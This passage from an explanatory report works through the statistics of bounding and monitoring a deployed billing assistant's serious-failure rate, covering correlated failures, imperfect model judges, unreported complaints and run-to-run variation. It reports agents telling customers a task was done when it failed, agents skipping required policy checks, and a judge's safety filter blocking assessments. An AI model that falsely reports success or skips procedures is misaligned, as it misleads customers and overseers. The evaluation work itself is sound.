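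If the failure rate doubles, about 100 failures occur each month and the reviewer finds one of them on average. One month's count is weak evidence of the change, since the chance of finding no failures is 61 per cent at the old rate and 37 per cent at the new one. The company would have to count for 18 months, and raise the alarm if the reviewer had found 15 or more failures, to have about a 79 per cent chance of noticing the change with a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm. By then the assistant would have failed about 1,800 times, 900 more than at the old rate.

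Checking every month can reveal a change sooner but creates more chances for a false alarm. If the company raised the alarm whenever a month's review found three or more failures, the chance of a false alarm would be 1.4 per cent in any month but 16 per cent over a year.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, a standard tool of industrial quality control, takes these repeated checks into account. It compares how probable the reviewer's findings are at the doubled rate and at the old rate p₀. After n reviewed conversations with k failures, the ratio of the two probabilities is very close to

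2ᵏ · e^(−n·p₀).

Each failure doubles the ratio, and each month of 5,000 conversations multiplies it by e^(−0.5). Taking the base-2 logarithm gives a running score that starts at zero, rises by 1 for each failure found and falls steadily by 0.72 a month. The score is kept from dropping below zero so that a long good record can't hide a later deterioration. The company raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold chosen to make false alarms acceptably rare.

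| Share of traffic reviewed | Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 4 | 9 years | 11 months |
| 1 per cent | 5 | 19 years | 14 months |
| 10 per cent | 7 | 8 years | 2 months |

The delays are for a score that is at zero when the failure rate doubles. Reviewing 10 per cent of traffic would take about eleven full-time staff. A tenfold rise is much easier to catch and would set off the first of these alarms in about a month.

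The test also needs a realistic value for p₀. The original 3,000 clean conversations showed only that the rate was probably below one in 1,000. If the company used that bound as p₀, the score would fall by 7.2 a month, and a rise from one failure in 10,000 to one in 5,000 would almost never set off the alarm.

These long delays also make it hard to learn how often past updates made the assistant worse, because the provider may replace the model again before the reviewer has found enough failures to tell.

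### When to test again

Simpler measurements can reveal a change sooner. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends tracking the length of a model's outputs and their similarity to earlier ones, and estimates that silent changes take between 24 hours and several weeks to detect. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set. It measures drift as the share of requests whose type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to a handover. This measure misses answers that change from right to wrong, so the company also has to score answers for correctness.

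Random variation limits these comparisons too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version gave a different answer 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time when they asked again. A rise in serious failures from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of conversations would be too small to detect amid that much variation. The company can use these checks to learn that the model has changed, but not whether its failure rate is still acceptable.

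Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers fully re-evaluate a model after a large shift in its capabilities or refusals, update its documentation after smaller drift in its answers to a large set of prompts, and log a disclosure after a change to a component such as a filter or the standing instructions. Facchini also wants changes in the model, rather than fixed intervals, to trigger new audits. But this works only if customers learn of the changes, and Facchini found that providers' notice periods ranged from zero to six months. The billing company therefore also needs a fixed review date, which Zhao recommends including in the claim.

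After a change to the model, reviewing another 3,000 conversations and finding no failures would restore the upper bound of 0.1 per cent without relying on the old version's record. This would take about 100 hours. An upper bound of 0.01 per cent would take about 1,000 hours.

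## Failures that are not independent from one query to the next

These bounds assume that the reviewed conversations are independent, but conversations can depend on each other. If the test conversations do, 3,000 of them provide less information than 3,000 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is too low. Dependence between failures in use doesn't change the expected number per month, but the failures arrive in batches, so the bad months are much worse.

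### How much 3,000 related conversations are worth

Suppose the 3,000 logged conversations come from only 150 customers, with 20 conversations each. A customer with an unusual contract may get wrong answers repeatedly, while most customers never get one. The correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same customer, r, is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they always match. For rare failures, r is roughly the chance that one conversation fails given that another with the same customer did. If r is 0.1 and the failure rate is one in 1,000, a customer who has had one failure has about a 10 per cent chance of another in any given conversation, 100 times the usual chance.

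The total of m independent outcomes, each with variance v, has variance mv. Correlation adds rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs in the group, which multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)r.

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of tests by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would provide as much information. Here the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 3,000 conversations are equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.29 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, or about 1,450 failures a month instead of 500.

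More conversations with the same customers would help little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1,500, the number of customers divided by r. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the same kind of limit for agents that attempt a fixed set of tasks many times. Extra attempts reduce the uncertainty about those tasks, but not about tasks outside the set.

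The company can avoid most of this loss by drawing single conversations at random from a large log, because few of them will then share a customer. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) compares the two ways of sampling on 946 documents, counting the sentences whose score exceeded a threshold. Sentences drawn one at a time had an effective sample size near 1,000, as independent draws should. Drawing whole documents instead cut the effective size by a factor of 3.1 when 20 per cent of sentences exceeded the threshold, and by a factor of 1.6 when 5 per cent did. The rarer event clustered less in these documents, so serious failures may not have the same r as common minor mistakes. They could also cluster more, for instance if most of them come from one faulty policy document.

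The bound of 0.29 per cent is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate, whereas the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* therefore recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each customer a separate failure probability drawn from a beta distribution. With r = 0.1, that model gives a bound of 0.18 per cent. If instead a few customers each have a 10 per cent chance of failure per conversation and the rest have none, the bound is 0.23 per cent. This is about the highest bound that r = 0.1 allows when each customer has a fixed failure probability, so the design effect is somewhat too cautious here.

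More seriously, the company cannot estimate r from a test without failures. It has to take r from other data or assume a value. If it cannot rule out r = 1, it has only 150 independent results, and the bound is 2 per cent.

### Clustered standard errors

Benchmarks for language models often contain groups of related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard correction for this from the social sciences to the evaluation of language models. The standard error of an average score measures how much the average would typically vary if someone drew new questions. Miller's clustered version is

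SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)],

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If a model tends to get questions in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring this ratio gives a design effect of about 9.3, so DROP's 9,622 questions give an estimate about as precise as 1,030 independent questions would. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each of its mathematics questions into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H.

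Later work has found larger effects. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule averages 0.90, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130. Accounting for this correlation widens the margin of error on a score of 75 per cent from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, too wide to separate the three leading models. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whom language models name in their answers, 2,400 answers in groups of 20 per prompt carried as much information as 407 independent answers. Repeated ratings by a model used as a judge can add even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

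Software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors automatically, but these can still be unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that error bars based on the normal distribution are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated tests in which each person wrote several texts. The intervals were accurate only after correcting both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of people.

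None of this helps when a test finds no failures. Every score then equals the average, so every product in Miller's formula is zero and the standard error is too. A company in this position needs a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial, and a defensible value of r. Developers rarely publish what outsiders would need to choose that value. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examined nine public documents on frontier models and found none that reported how the test results depended on each other.

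### Conservative inference with doubts about independence

An assessor may have good reasons to believe that tests are independent without being certain of it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, add this doubt to conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a few stated beliefs and assumes the worst about everything else. They use a model with two unknowns. One is the failure probability p, and the other, λ, is the probability that the next test fails when the last one did. If λ = p, the tests are independent. If λ is larger than p, both failures and successes tend to come in runs. The chance of n tests without a failure is

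(1 − p) · [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹.

With λ = 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. A billing assistant that fails in one conversation in 1,000 would have a 74 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests, compared with 5 per cent under independence. With λ = 1, every result matches the first, so the chance of seeing no failures is 1 − p however many tests are run.

The assessor assigns probabilities to positive dependence (λ above p) and negative dependence (λ below p), and the remaining probability goes to independence. The method then assumes the worst case, in which the probability of positive dependence is placed on a system that is slightly worse than the required bound and has λ = 1.

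Salako and Zhao tried this with a required bound of one failure in 10,000 demands, a target from the Sizewell B assessment. They considered three assessors who all expected a failure probability of one in 10,000 on average, but whose confidence that the system met the bound ranged from 60 to 83 per cent. Each gave 5 per cent probability to positive dependence and 5 per cent to negative. At first, tests without failures raised their confidence almost as fast as under independence. Later it rose more slowly, reached a peak and fell towards zero. Allowing for negative dependence made no visible difference, because a long run without failures is evidence against it.

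The same thing can happen to the billing company. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident that the assistant fails at most once in 10,000 conversations, and wants to claim that the rate is below one in 1,000. The table shows its confidence in that claim when it is certain that failures are independent, and when it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they are positively dependent.

| Conversations without a failure | Certain of independence | 1 per cent doubt |
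|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 3,000 | 99.3 per cent | 97.9 per cent |
| 5,000 | 99.9 per cent | 98.1 per cent |
| 30,000 | almost 100 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 100,000 | almost 100 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

As the test grows, any system with a fixed p above zero and λ below 1 becomes less and less likely to have passed it. A system with λ = 1 does not become less likely to have passed, so it is eventually the only explanation left for the pass. The company has also said very little about how good the assistant might be, so the worst prior puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly one failure in 10,000. An assistant with that failure rate would almost certainly have failed at least once in 100,000 conversations.

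A possibility that the system has no faults prevents this collapse. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider a nuclear protection system that is simple enough for an assessor to be 70 per cent confident that it contains none. A perfect system passes every test, so it remains a good explanation for any clean record, and confidence in a bound keeps rising. But it rises towards a limit of about

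0.7/(0.7 + φ),

where φ is the probability of positive dependence. With φ at 5 per cent, confidence can never exceed 93 per cent, however many tests the system passes.

After 100,000 clean tests, an assessor who is certain of independence can claim with 99 per cent confidence that this system's failure probability is at most 0.000037. By Salako and Zhao's formula, a 0.35 per cent doubt about independence raises that bound only to 0.000044. If the assessor is instead 70 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000, and rules out the possibility that the system never fails, the bound under independence is 0.000047. The same 0.35 per cent doubt then raises the bound to 0.1 or more, at least 2,000 times as high. A 0.25 per cent doubt would raise it only to 0.00008, and few assessors could say whether their doubt is 0.25 or 0.35 per cent.

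A record with a few failures can eventually support more confidence than a record with none. A single failure among many successes rules out λ = 1, because under λ = 1 every result would be the same. After enough further successes, the best remaining explanation is a low failure rate, and confidence can approach certainty, though each failure greatly increases the number of successes the assessor needs. But if the failures are isolated and the assessor considers positive dependence at least as probable as the system meeting its design target, the conservative confidence is zero no matter how long testing continues.

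λ = 1 is absurd if taken literally for an assistant that starts each conversation afresh. Salako and Zhao connect it with more ordinary problems, such as test cases that are all easy, a generator that never produces the inputs that cause failures, or a judge that misses failures. Any of these could produce a test record of any length with no recorded failures. A company that has recorded no failures in 100,000 conversations would therefore learn more by checking the sample and the judge than by running another 100,000, though it should not conclude that its assistant is bad.

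In the model, each result depends only on the one before it, and the kind of dependence stays the same throughout the test. The model would not fit the 150 customers well if their conversations were interleaved in the log.

### Months with the same average and different worst cases

Dependence between failures also matters after release, because all the customers use the same model, standing instructions and policy documents. Failures come in bursts only when a change, such as a faulty update or a new tariff, affects many conversations at once. If the assistant has a fixed weakness and customers run into it at unrelated times, the number of failures each month will vary little.

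Each row of the table has an expected 500 failures a month. The incidents occur at random times, and each causes the same number of failures.

| How failures arrive | Standard deviation | Months without a failure | Total exceeded in at most one month in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 22 | Practically none | 537 |
| Ten incidents a month, 50 failures each | 158 | Practically none | 750 |
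| One incident a month, 500 failures each | 500 | 37 per cent | 1,500 |
| One incident a year, 6,000 failures each | 1,732 | 92 per cent | 6,000 |

A manager who saw only the average could not tell these services apart. The company in the last row would probably have no failures in its first six months and might believe that the assistant was nearly perfect.

The design effect grows with the number of correlated conversations, so a correlation too weak to notice in a test can account for most of the variation in use. If any two conversations in the same month have a correlation of 0.001, the design effect is 4 for a test of 3,000 conversations from that month and about 500 for all 500,000 of the month's conversations. A design effect of 500 raises the standard deviation from 22 to 500, as in the third row.

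The assistant described earlier mishandles every bill spanning a tariff change. If one conversation in 5,000 concerns such a bill, averaged over the year, the assistant fails 1,200 times a year. If the company changes its tariffs once a year and customers ask about the affected bills within a month, all 1,200 failures fall in that month. A test of 3,000 conversations from that month would contain about seven failures, and a test from any other month would contain none. Choosing different customers within the same month doesn't help, so the company would have to spread its test over the year.

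Bursts are harder to handle but easier to notice. If 500 failures are spread over a month, about 17 occur each day, and a reviewer who reads 1 per cent of conversations finds about one every six days. If all 500 occur on one day, the reviewer can expect to find five that day. A company that reviews conversations promptly and can withdraw an update may therefore stop a burst early. It can also limit the size of a burst by giving each update to a few customers first. Moving some customers to a different model would help only if the two models did not fail together.

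### Agents that remember

When a system keeps a memory, one error can cause the next. Salako and Zhao list similar mechanisms in conventional software. A failure may corrupt the program's internal state, or the inputs may drift into a region where the program fails and stay there for a while, as when an aircraft flies through turbulence. Both can happen with an AI agent, which may write a false note about a customer, read it in later conversations, and give answers that lead the customer to ask further questions based on the mistake.

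*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* presents a method that assumes fresh sessions, but it also includes a small experiment on memory. The researchers asked a model roughly 300 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ in one session and kept the whole history, which grew to about 200 kilobytes. To represent the effect of memory, they then recalculated the model's reliability with its BoolQ accuracy raised from 91.5 per cent to 94 and 94.5 per cent. The estimates shifted smoothly, and the researchers concluded that their results are robust within this range. However, the recalculation changed the average accuracy, not the tendency of errors to follow one another, so it provides little evidence about how failures cluster in an agent.

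For systems with memory, the paper suggests replacing independent trials with Markov or hidden-state models. In a Markov model, the chance of each result depends on the current state. In Salako and Zhao's version, that state is whether the last test failed. In a hidden-state model, the chance of failure depends on a condition the tester cannot see directly, such as whether the agent's notes contain an error. Such an error can remain through several successful conversations before it causes harm.

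Suppose the billing assistant keeps notes on each customer. With correct notes it fails in 0.05 per cent of conversations, and with a false note in 20 per cent. Each conversation has a 0.01 per cent chance of adding a false note and, if there is one, a 5 per cent chance of correcting it. In the long run, the share of conversations that start with a false note is

0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.05) = 0.2 per cent,

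and the overall failure rate is about 0.09 per cent. After a failure, the same customer's next conversation fails with a probability of about 8.5 per cent, nearly 100 times the average.

A test that starts every conversation with empty notes would measure a failure rate of 0.05 per cent and miss almost half the failures. Testing with real customers soon after launch would also miss some, because false notes take time to build up. After 20 conversations with a customer, the share of false notes is only about two thirds of its long-run level. When the failure rate changes over time like this, Salako and Zhao recommend that assessors estimate the chance of a future period without failure instead of a single failure probability. If all customers share one memory, a false note can affect everyone at once and cause the kind of burst described above.

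Hidden-state models need data that a clean test does not provide, because nobody can estimate how long errors persist without seeing any. A simpler approach is to count everything between two resets of the memory as one test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* takes this approach, counting a series of a hundred probes as one trial when an expert chooses each probe based on the model's last reply. For the assistant with notes, the unit would be a customer's whole history. The 3,000 clean conversations then become 150 clean histories, which give an upper bound of 2 per cent on the chance that a history of 20 conversations contains a serious failure. This bound allows any dependence within a history, but it requires the histories to be independent of each other and does not cover longer histories.

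## Errors in deciding what counts as a failure

Every bound so far treats the recorded results as correct, but the company records only a judge's verdict on each conversation. A judge can miss a failure or flag a good answer, so the measured rate mixes the assistant's failures with the judge's errors. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of failures that the judge catches, and specificity (Sp) is the share of good outputs that it passes. If the assistant fails with probability p, the share of conversations that the judge flags is

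f = Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p).

The first term counts real failures and the second counts false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (f + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

The correction can work well when failures are common. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge marked 37.9 per cent of the answers wrong, while the humans marked only 28.0 per cent wrong. The judge caught 96.8 per cent of the wrong answers but passed only 85 per cent of the good ones, partly because it failed accurate but incomplete answers. Using those two rates, the formula corrects the judge's 37.9 per cent to the humans' 28.0 per cent.

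### Missed failures and false alarms when failures are rare

Suppose the billing company's judge catches 60 per cent of serious failures and raises no false alarms. The judge then flags a conversation with probability 0.6p, so 3,000 conversations without a flag give an upper bound of 0.0998/0.6, or about 0.17 per cent, instead of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, the company could have up to about 830 serious failures a month. It would need about 5,000 conversations without a flag to restore the original bound.

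This calculation requires the judge's sensitivity, which the company can measure only on known failures. If the judge catches 12 out of 20, its true sensitivity could be as low as 39 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and the upper bound on p rises to about 0.25 per cent. Finding 20 failures is also hard, because if one conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, reviewers would have to read about 200,000 conversations. The company could write artificial failures instead, but those may be easier for the judge to detect.

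Now suppose that the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000, and that the assistant fails in one conversation in 10,000. In a month, the judge flags all 50 failures and about 500 good conversations, so 91 per cent of its flags are false. The flagged rate is 11 times the true failure rate.

A person can remove these false alarms by rereading the 550 flagged conversations, which takes about 18 hours. Subtracting them with the formula is much harder, because an error of one in 10,000 in the specificity changes the estimate by as much as the failure rate itself. Reviewers would have to read about 400,000 good conversations, or seven years' work for one person, to measure the specificity with a standard error of one in 20,000. Missed failures are the more serious problem, since nobody normally rereads the conversations the judge passed.

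### Measured error rates of model judges

A model judge's accuracy depends heavily on the task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 whether the two comments in each of 164 pairs from scientific peer reviews were similar. The model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87 per cent) and rejected 91 of the other 94 (97 per cent). A judge with that specificity would wrongly flag about 16,000 of the billing assistant's conversations every month.

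In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. The three models averaged 92 per cent accuracy on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test of AI judges, but 71 per cent on 300 pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF.

Overall accuracy does not show whether a judge tends to miss failures or to raise false alarms. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judges on responses that may violate human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar all missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for each acceptable response it flagged, or about five when it was given worked examples. Another judge's safety filter often blocked it from assessing the responses that violated the standard.

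Agents can also mislead a judge by reporting success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a program checked the final state of the database. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures they told the customer that they had done the job. Advani tested whether five model judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could tell these false successes from real ones. The score was the chance that a judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident closing messages seemed to mislead the judges. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The judges are older than today's best models, but checking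 the database directly avoids the problem.

The procedure around the model also matters. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, the agent's automatic quality check flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction formula cannot estimate the defect rate here, because with no flags it gives zero or a negative number.

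The model behind the check recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about shopping carts and order confirmations under brand voice. The final check did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule, so a more capable model would not have changed the result.

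Human judges miss failures too. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators review the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, including eight that both flagged. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one annotator had missed a real defect. The second annotator flagged only about half of the conversations the first did, so a sensitivity of 60 per cent is not especially pessimistic.

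### Correcting a model judge with human checks

Prediction-powered inference combines a model's verdicts on a large sample with human verdicts on a small random part of it. Count each verdict as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

estimated p = f + average of (human verdict − model verdict),

where the average runs over the conversations that people checked. If the model flags too many good answers, the second term is negative and brings the estimate down. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a refined version, PPI++, which gives the model's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

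This method works even with a poor judge because the cases that humans check are chosen at random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method in simulations where every judge got the same 8 per cent of cases wrong. The error bars stayed valid because they depended on the random human checks. Using a better judge only reduces the number of checks needed.

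For rare failures, the reduction is small. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that if a study needs n human reviews without a model, it still needs at least

n · (1 − ρ²)

with unlimited model verdicts, where ρ is the correlation between the human and model verdicts. In one of Kim's examples ρ² is 0.7, and 65 human reviews with 2,000 model verdicts do the work of 200 human reviews. When failures are rare, ρ² is roughly the sensitivity multiplied by the share of flags that are real. For the judge whose flags are 91 per cent false, that is about 0.09. Estimating a failure rate of one in 10,000 with a standard error of half its value takes 40,000 human reviews without this judge and at least 36,000 with it.

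Lee and colleagues asked when it is better to use human reviews to measure a judge's errors than to estimate the failure rate directly. By their formula, when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, measuring its errors is better only if it makes them about as rarely as the system fails. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 99.9 per cent.

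Other methods make better use of the same labels but do not remove this difficulty. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that certifies a failure rate below a chosen limit while allowing for uncertainty about the judge. Its main illustration used a limit of 25 per cent, far above the rates that matter for serious accidents. Even at that limit, every practical method did worse than a version of the test that was given the judge's exact error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate together with the judge's error rates, which it restricts to a plausible range. Also grouping outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30 per cent.

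When failures are rare, the company does better to treat flagged and unflagged conversations separately. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends checking both, because the failures the judge misses are among the unflagged conversations, and reviewers rarely find them by reading at random. Suppose reviewers read all 550 flagged conversations and confirm 50 failures, then read 3,000 random unflagged conversations and find no failures. The judge could still be missing up to 500 failures a month, the same limit the original test gave.

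Reviewers can check more cases where misses seem likely, for instance where the judge was unsure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that this is valid even if the judge's stated confidence is inaccurate, provided that reviewers check a random sample within each confidence group and weight the groups by size. Checking more of the likely misses helps reviewers find them, but if they find none, the worst-case bound is lowest when they have sampled each group in proportion to its size.

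The company should also remeasure the judge's errors whenever it changes the assistant. Fiedler measured Se + Sp − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, on answers from two models. With Gemma 4 31B as judge, the values were 0.64 and 0.67 for mathematics but 0.18 and 0.53 for biology. The correction divides by this number, so using one model's value for both can badly distort a comparison between them. In one of Fiedler's cases, doing so ranked the worse model first with high confidence.

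### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

A company that uses several judges cannot assume they are right when they agree, because judges who all make the same mistake also agree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that the judges' scores and disagreements cannot reveal a shared error without outside evidence or further assumptions.

Shared errors are common in practice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another that 100 people had each already answered. All nine models agreed on 319 questions, but matched the human majority on only 90.9 per cent of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. On RewardBench, the three newer models in Hossain and colleagues' test made the same error 7.7 times as often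 as independent judges would have. On the safety pairs, their majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy.

A second judge can still help a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models make the same error. If each misses a share m of failures and the correlation between their misses is r, both miss a share

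m² + r · m(1 − m).

If two judges each miss 40 per cent of failures (m) and their errors are independent, they would both miss 16 per cent. If their errors have a correlation r of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues measured on RewardBench, they would both miss 29 per cent. In that case, if neither judge flags any of the 3,000 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.14 per cent, compared with 0.17 per cent for one judge.

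Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without human labels by asking two models about both a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so the check misses the error.

### Failures that nobody reports

After release, a company may count complaints instead of reviewing conversations. It then counts a failure only if the customer notices it, reports it and reaches someone who records it correctly. Suppose this happens for one serious failure in 20. A month of 500,000 conversations without a complaint then provides only as much evidence as 25,000 reviewed conversations without a failure, and the upper bound is about 60 failures a month instead of three. If customers report fewer than 0.6 per cent of failures, a month without complaints is weaker evidence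 than the original test of 3,000 conversations with an accurate judge.

False successes are especially likely to go unreported, because the customer believes that the problem is solved. In Advani's simulations, false successes made up 45 to 47 per cent of failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3 per cent in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. A customer who is told that a billing dispute is closed may not learn otherwise until the next bill. The customer may then phone a human, who records a new dispute without connecting it to the assistant. A customer whose bill is too low may never complain.

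The share of failures that users report can also change from one version to the next. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions were more often correct, but also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which people overlooked. Suppose a new version of the billing assistant still fails 500 times a month, but its errors are more plausible, so customers report 2 per cent of them instead of 5. Complaints fall from 25 to 10, and the company might think the assistant has improved by 60 per cent.

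Unreported failures weaken any argument that a system must be reliable because it has served many people without incident. To estimate the share of failures that customers report, a company has to find failures independently, for example by comparing what its assistant told customers with later corrections to their bills. Without such a check, more users make the record look better but don't necessarily make it more informative.

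### Severity behind a pass-or-fail line

Zhao's example claim counts every failure at level 3 or above on a severity scale, so a moderately wrong bill and the disclosure of a customer's account details can count equally. Suppose one version of the assistant misstates 500 bills a month, and another misstates 400 but discloses ten customers' details. The second version has 18 per cent fewer failures. But if the company considers a disclosure 1,000 times as bad as a misstated bill, the second version does about 21 times as much harm.

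A judge's overall sensitivity can hide the same difference. Suppose the company tests the judge on 100 known failures, and it catches 60 of the 95 moderate ones and none of the five severe ones. Its sensitivity is 60 per cent overall but may be zero for severe failures. If it is zero, 3,000 conversations without a flag provide no bound on the rate of severe failures. In a realistic example from Zhang and colleagues, a simulated customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart and asks to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the cart first, but the judge's form had no category for safety, so the judge classified the case under brand voice and passed the order.

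A check of only the final result can also miss serious violations along the way. For example, an assistant that issues the right refund without verifying the customer's identity would pass. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues, who found that 27 to 78 per cent of the successes reported on a customer-service benchmark involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required policy check.

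The company can reduce these problems by making a separate claim for each severity level and measuring the judge's sensitivity at each. Zhao recommends that experts grade a sample and that the scale include reference cases for each level. But even with a perfect judge, 3,000 clean conversations are consistent with up to 500 disclosures of private data a month. That is the same limit as for wrong bills, although the company would tolerate far fewer disclosures. For the worst failures, the company needs either a much larger test or a safeguard outside the model, such as conventional code that blocks access to other customers' accounts.

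## Repeated runs of a model whose output varies

Even a perfect judge would have seen only one run of each of the 3,000 test conversations. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, one success doesn't show that the next attempt will succeed. A tester has to run the same task several times to estimate how often the model succeeds at it.

### Why the same prompt can succeed and later fail

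The most obvious cause of varying output is sampling, the random choice of each piece of text. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable piece, so the same prompt should in principle always give the same output.

Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next piece of text, its output often varies between runs because computers round the result of every addition. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which numbers inside the model are added. If two pieces of text are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.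 Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents five times on each task and set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. The agents still often succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others.

An agent's surroundings vary too. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents three times on each task from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop computer work. For three open models, they set the temperature to zero and used software that removes the effect of batch size. The share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded rose from 15 to 21 per cent for one model and from 13 to 18 per cent for another, but fell from 22 to 17 per cent for the third. All three models still completed some tasks on one run and failed them on another, so part of the variation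 must have come from elsewhere, such as small differences in what was on the screen. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, the share for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61 to 56 per cent.

Vague instructions were another cause. An agent that interprets an unclear request differently on each run will pass a fixed check only some of the time. Rewriting the instructions to state what counted as success raised GPT-5's share from 45 to 58 per cent. A developer can therefore remove some of what looks like randomness in the model by clarifying the task description.

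### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Let θ be the probability that one run of a particular task succeeds. Testers use three measures, each averaged over tasks. For a single task, pass@1 is θ. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, or 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, or θᵏ. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for simulated customer service, where a company needs the agent to handle the same request correctly every time. If θ is 80 per cent, at least one of ten runs will almost certainly succeed, but all ten will succeed only about 11 per cent of the time.

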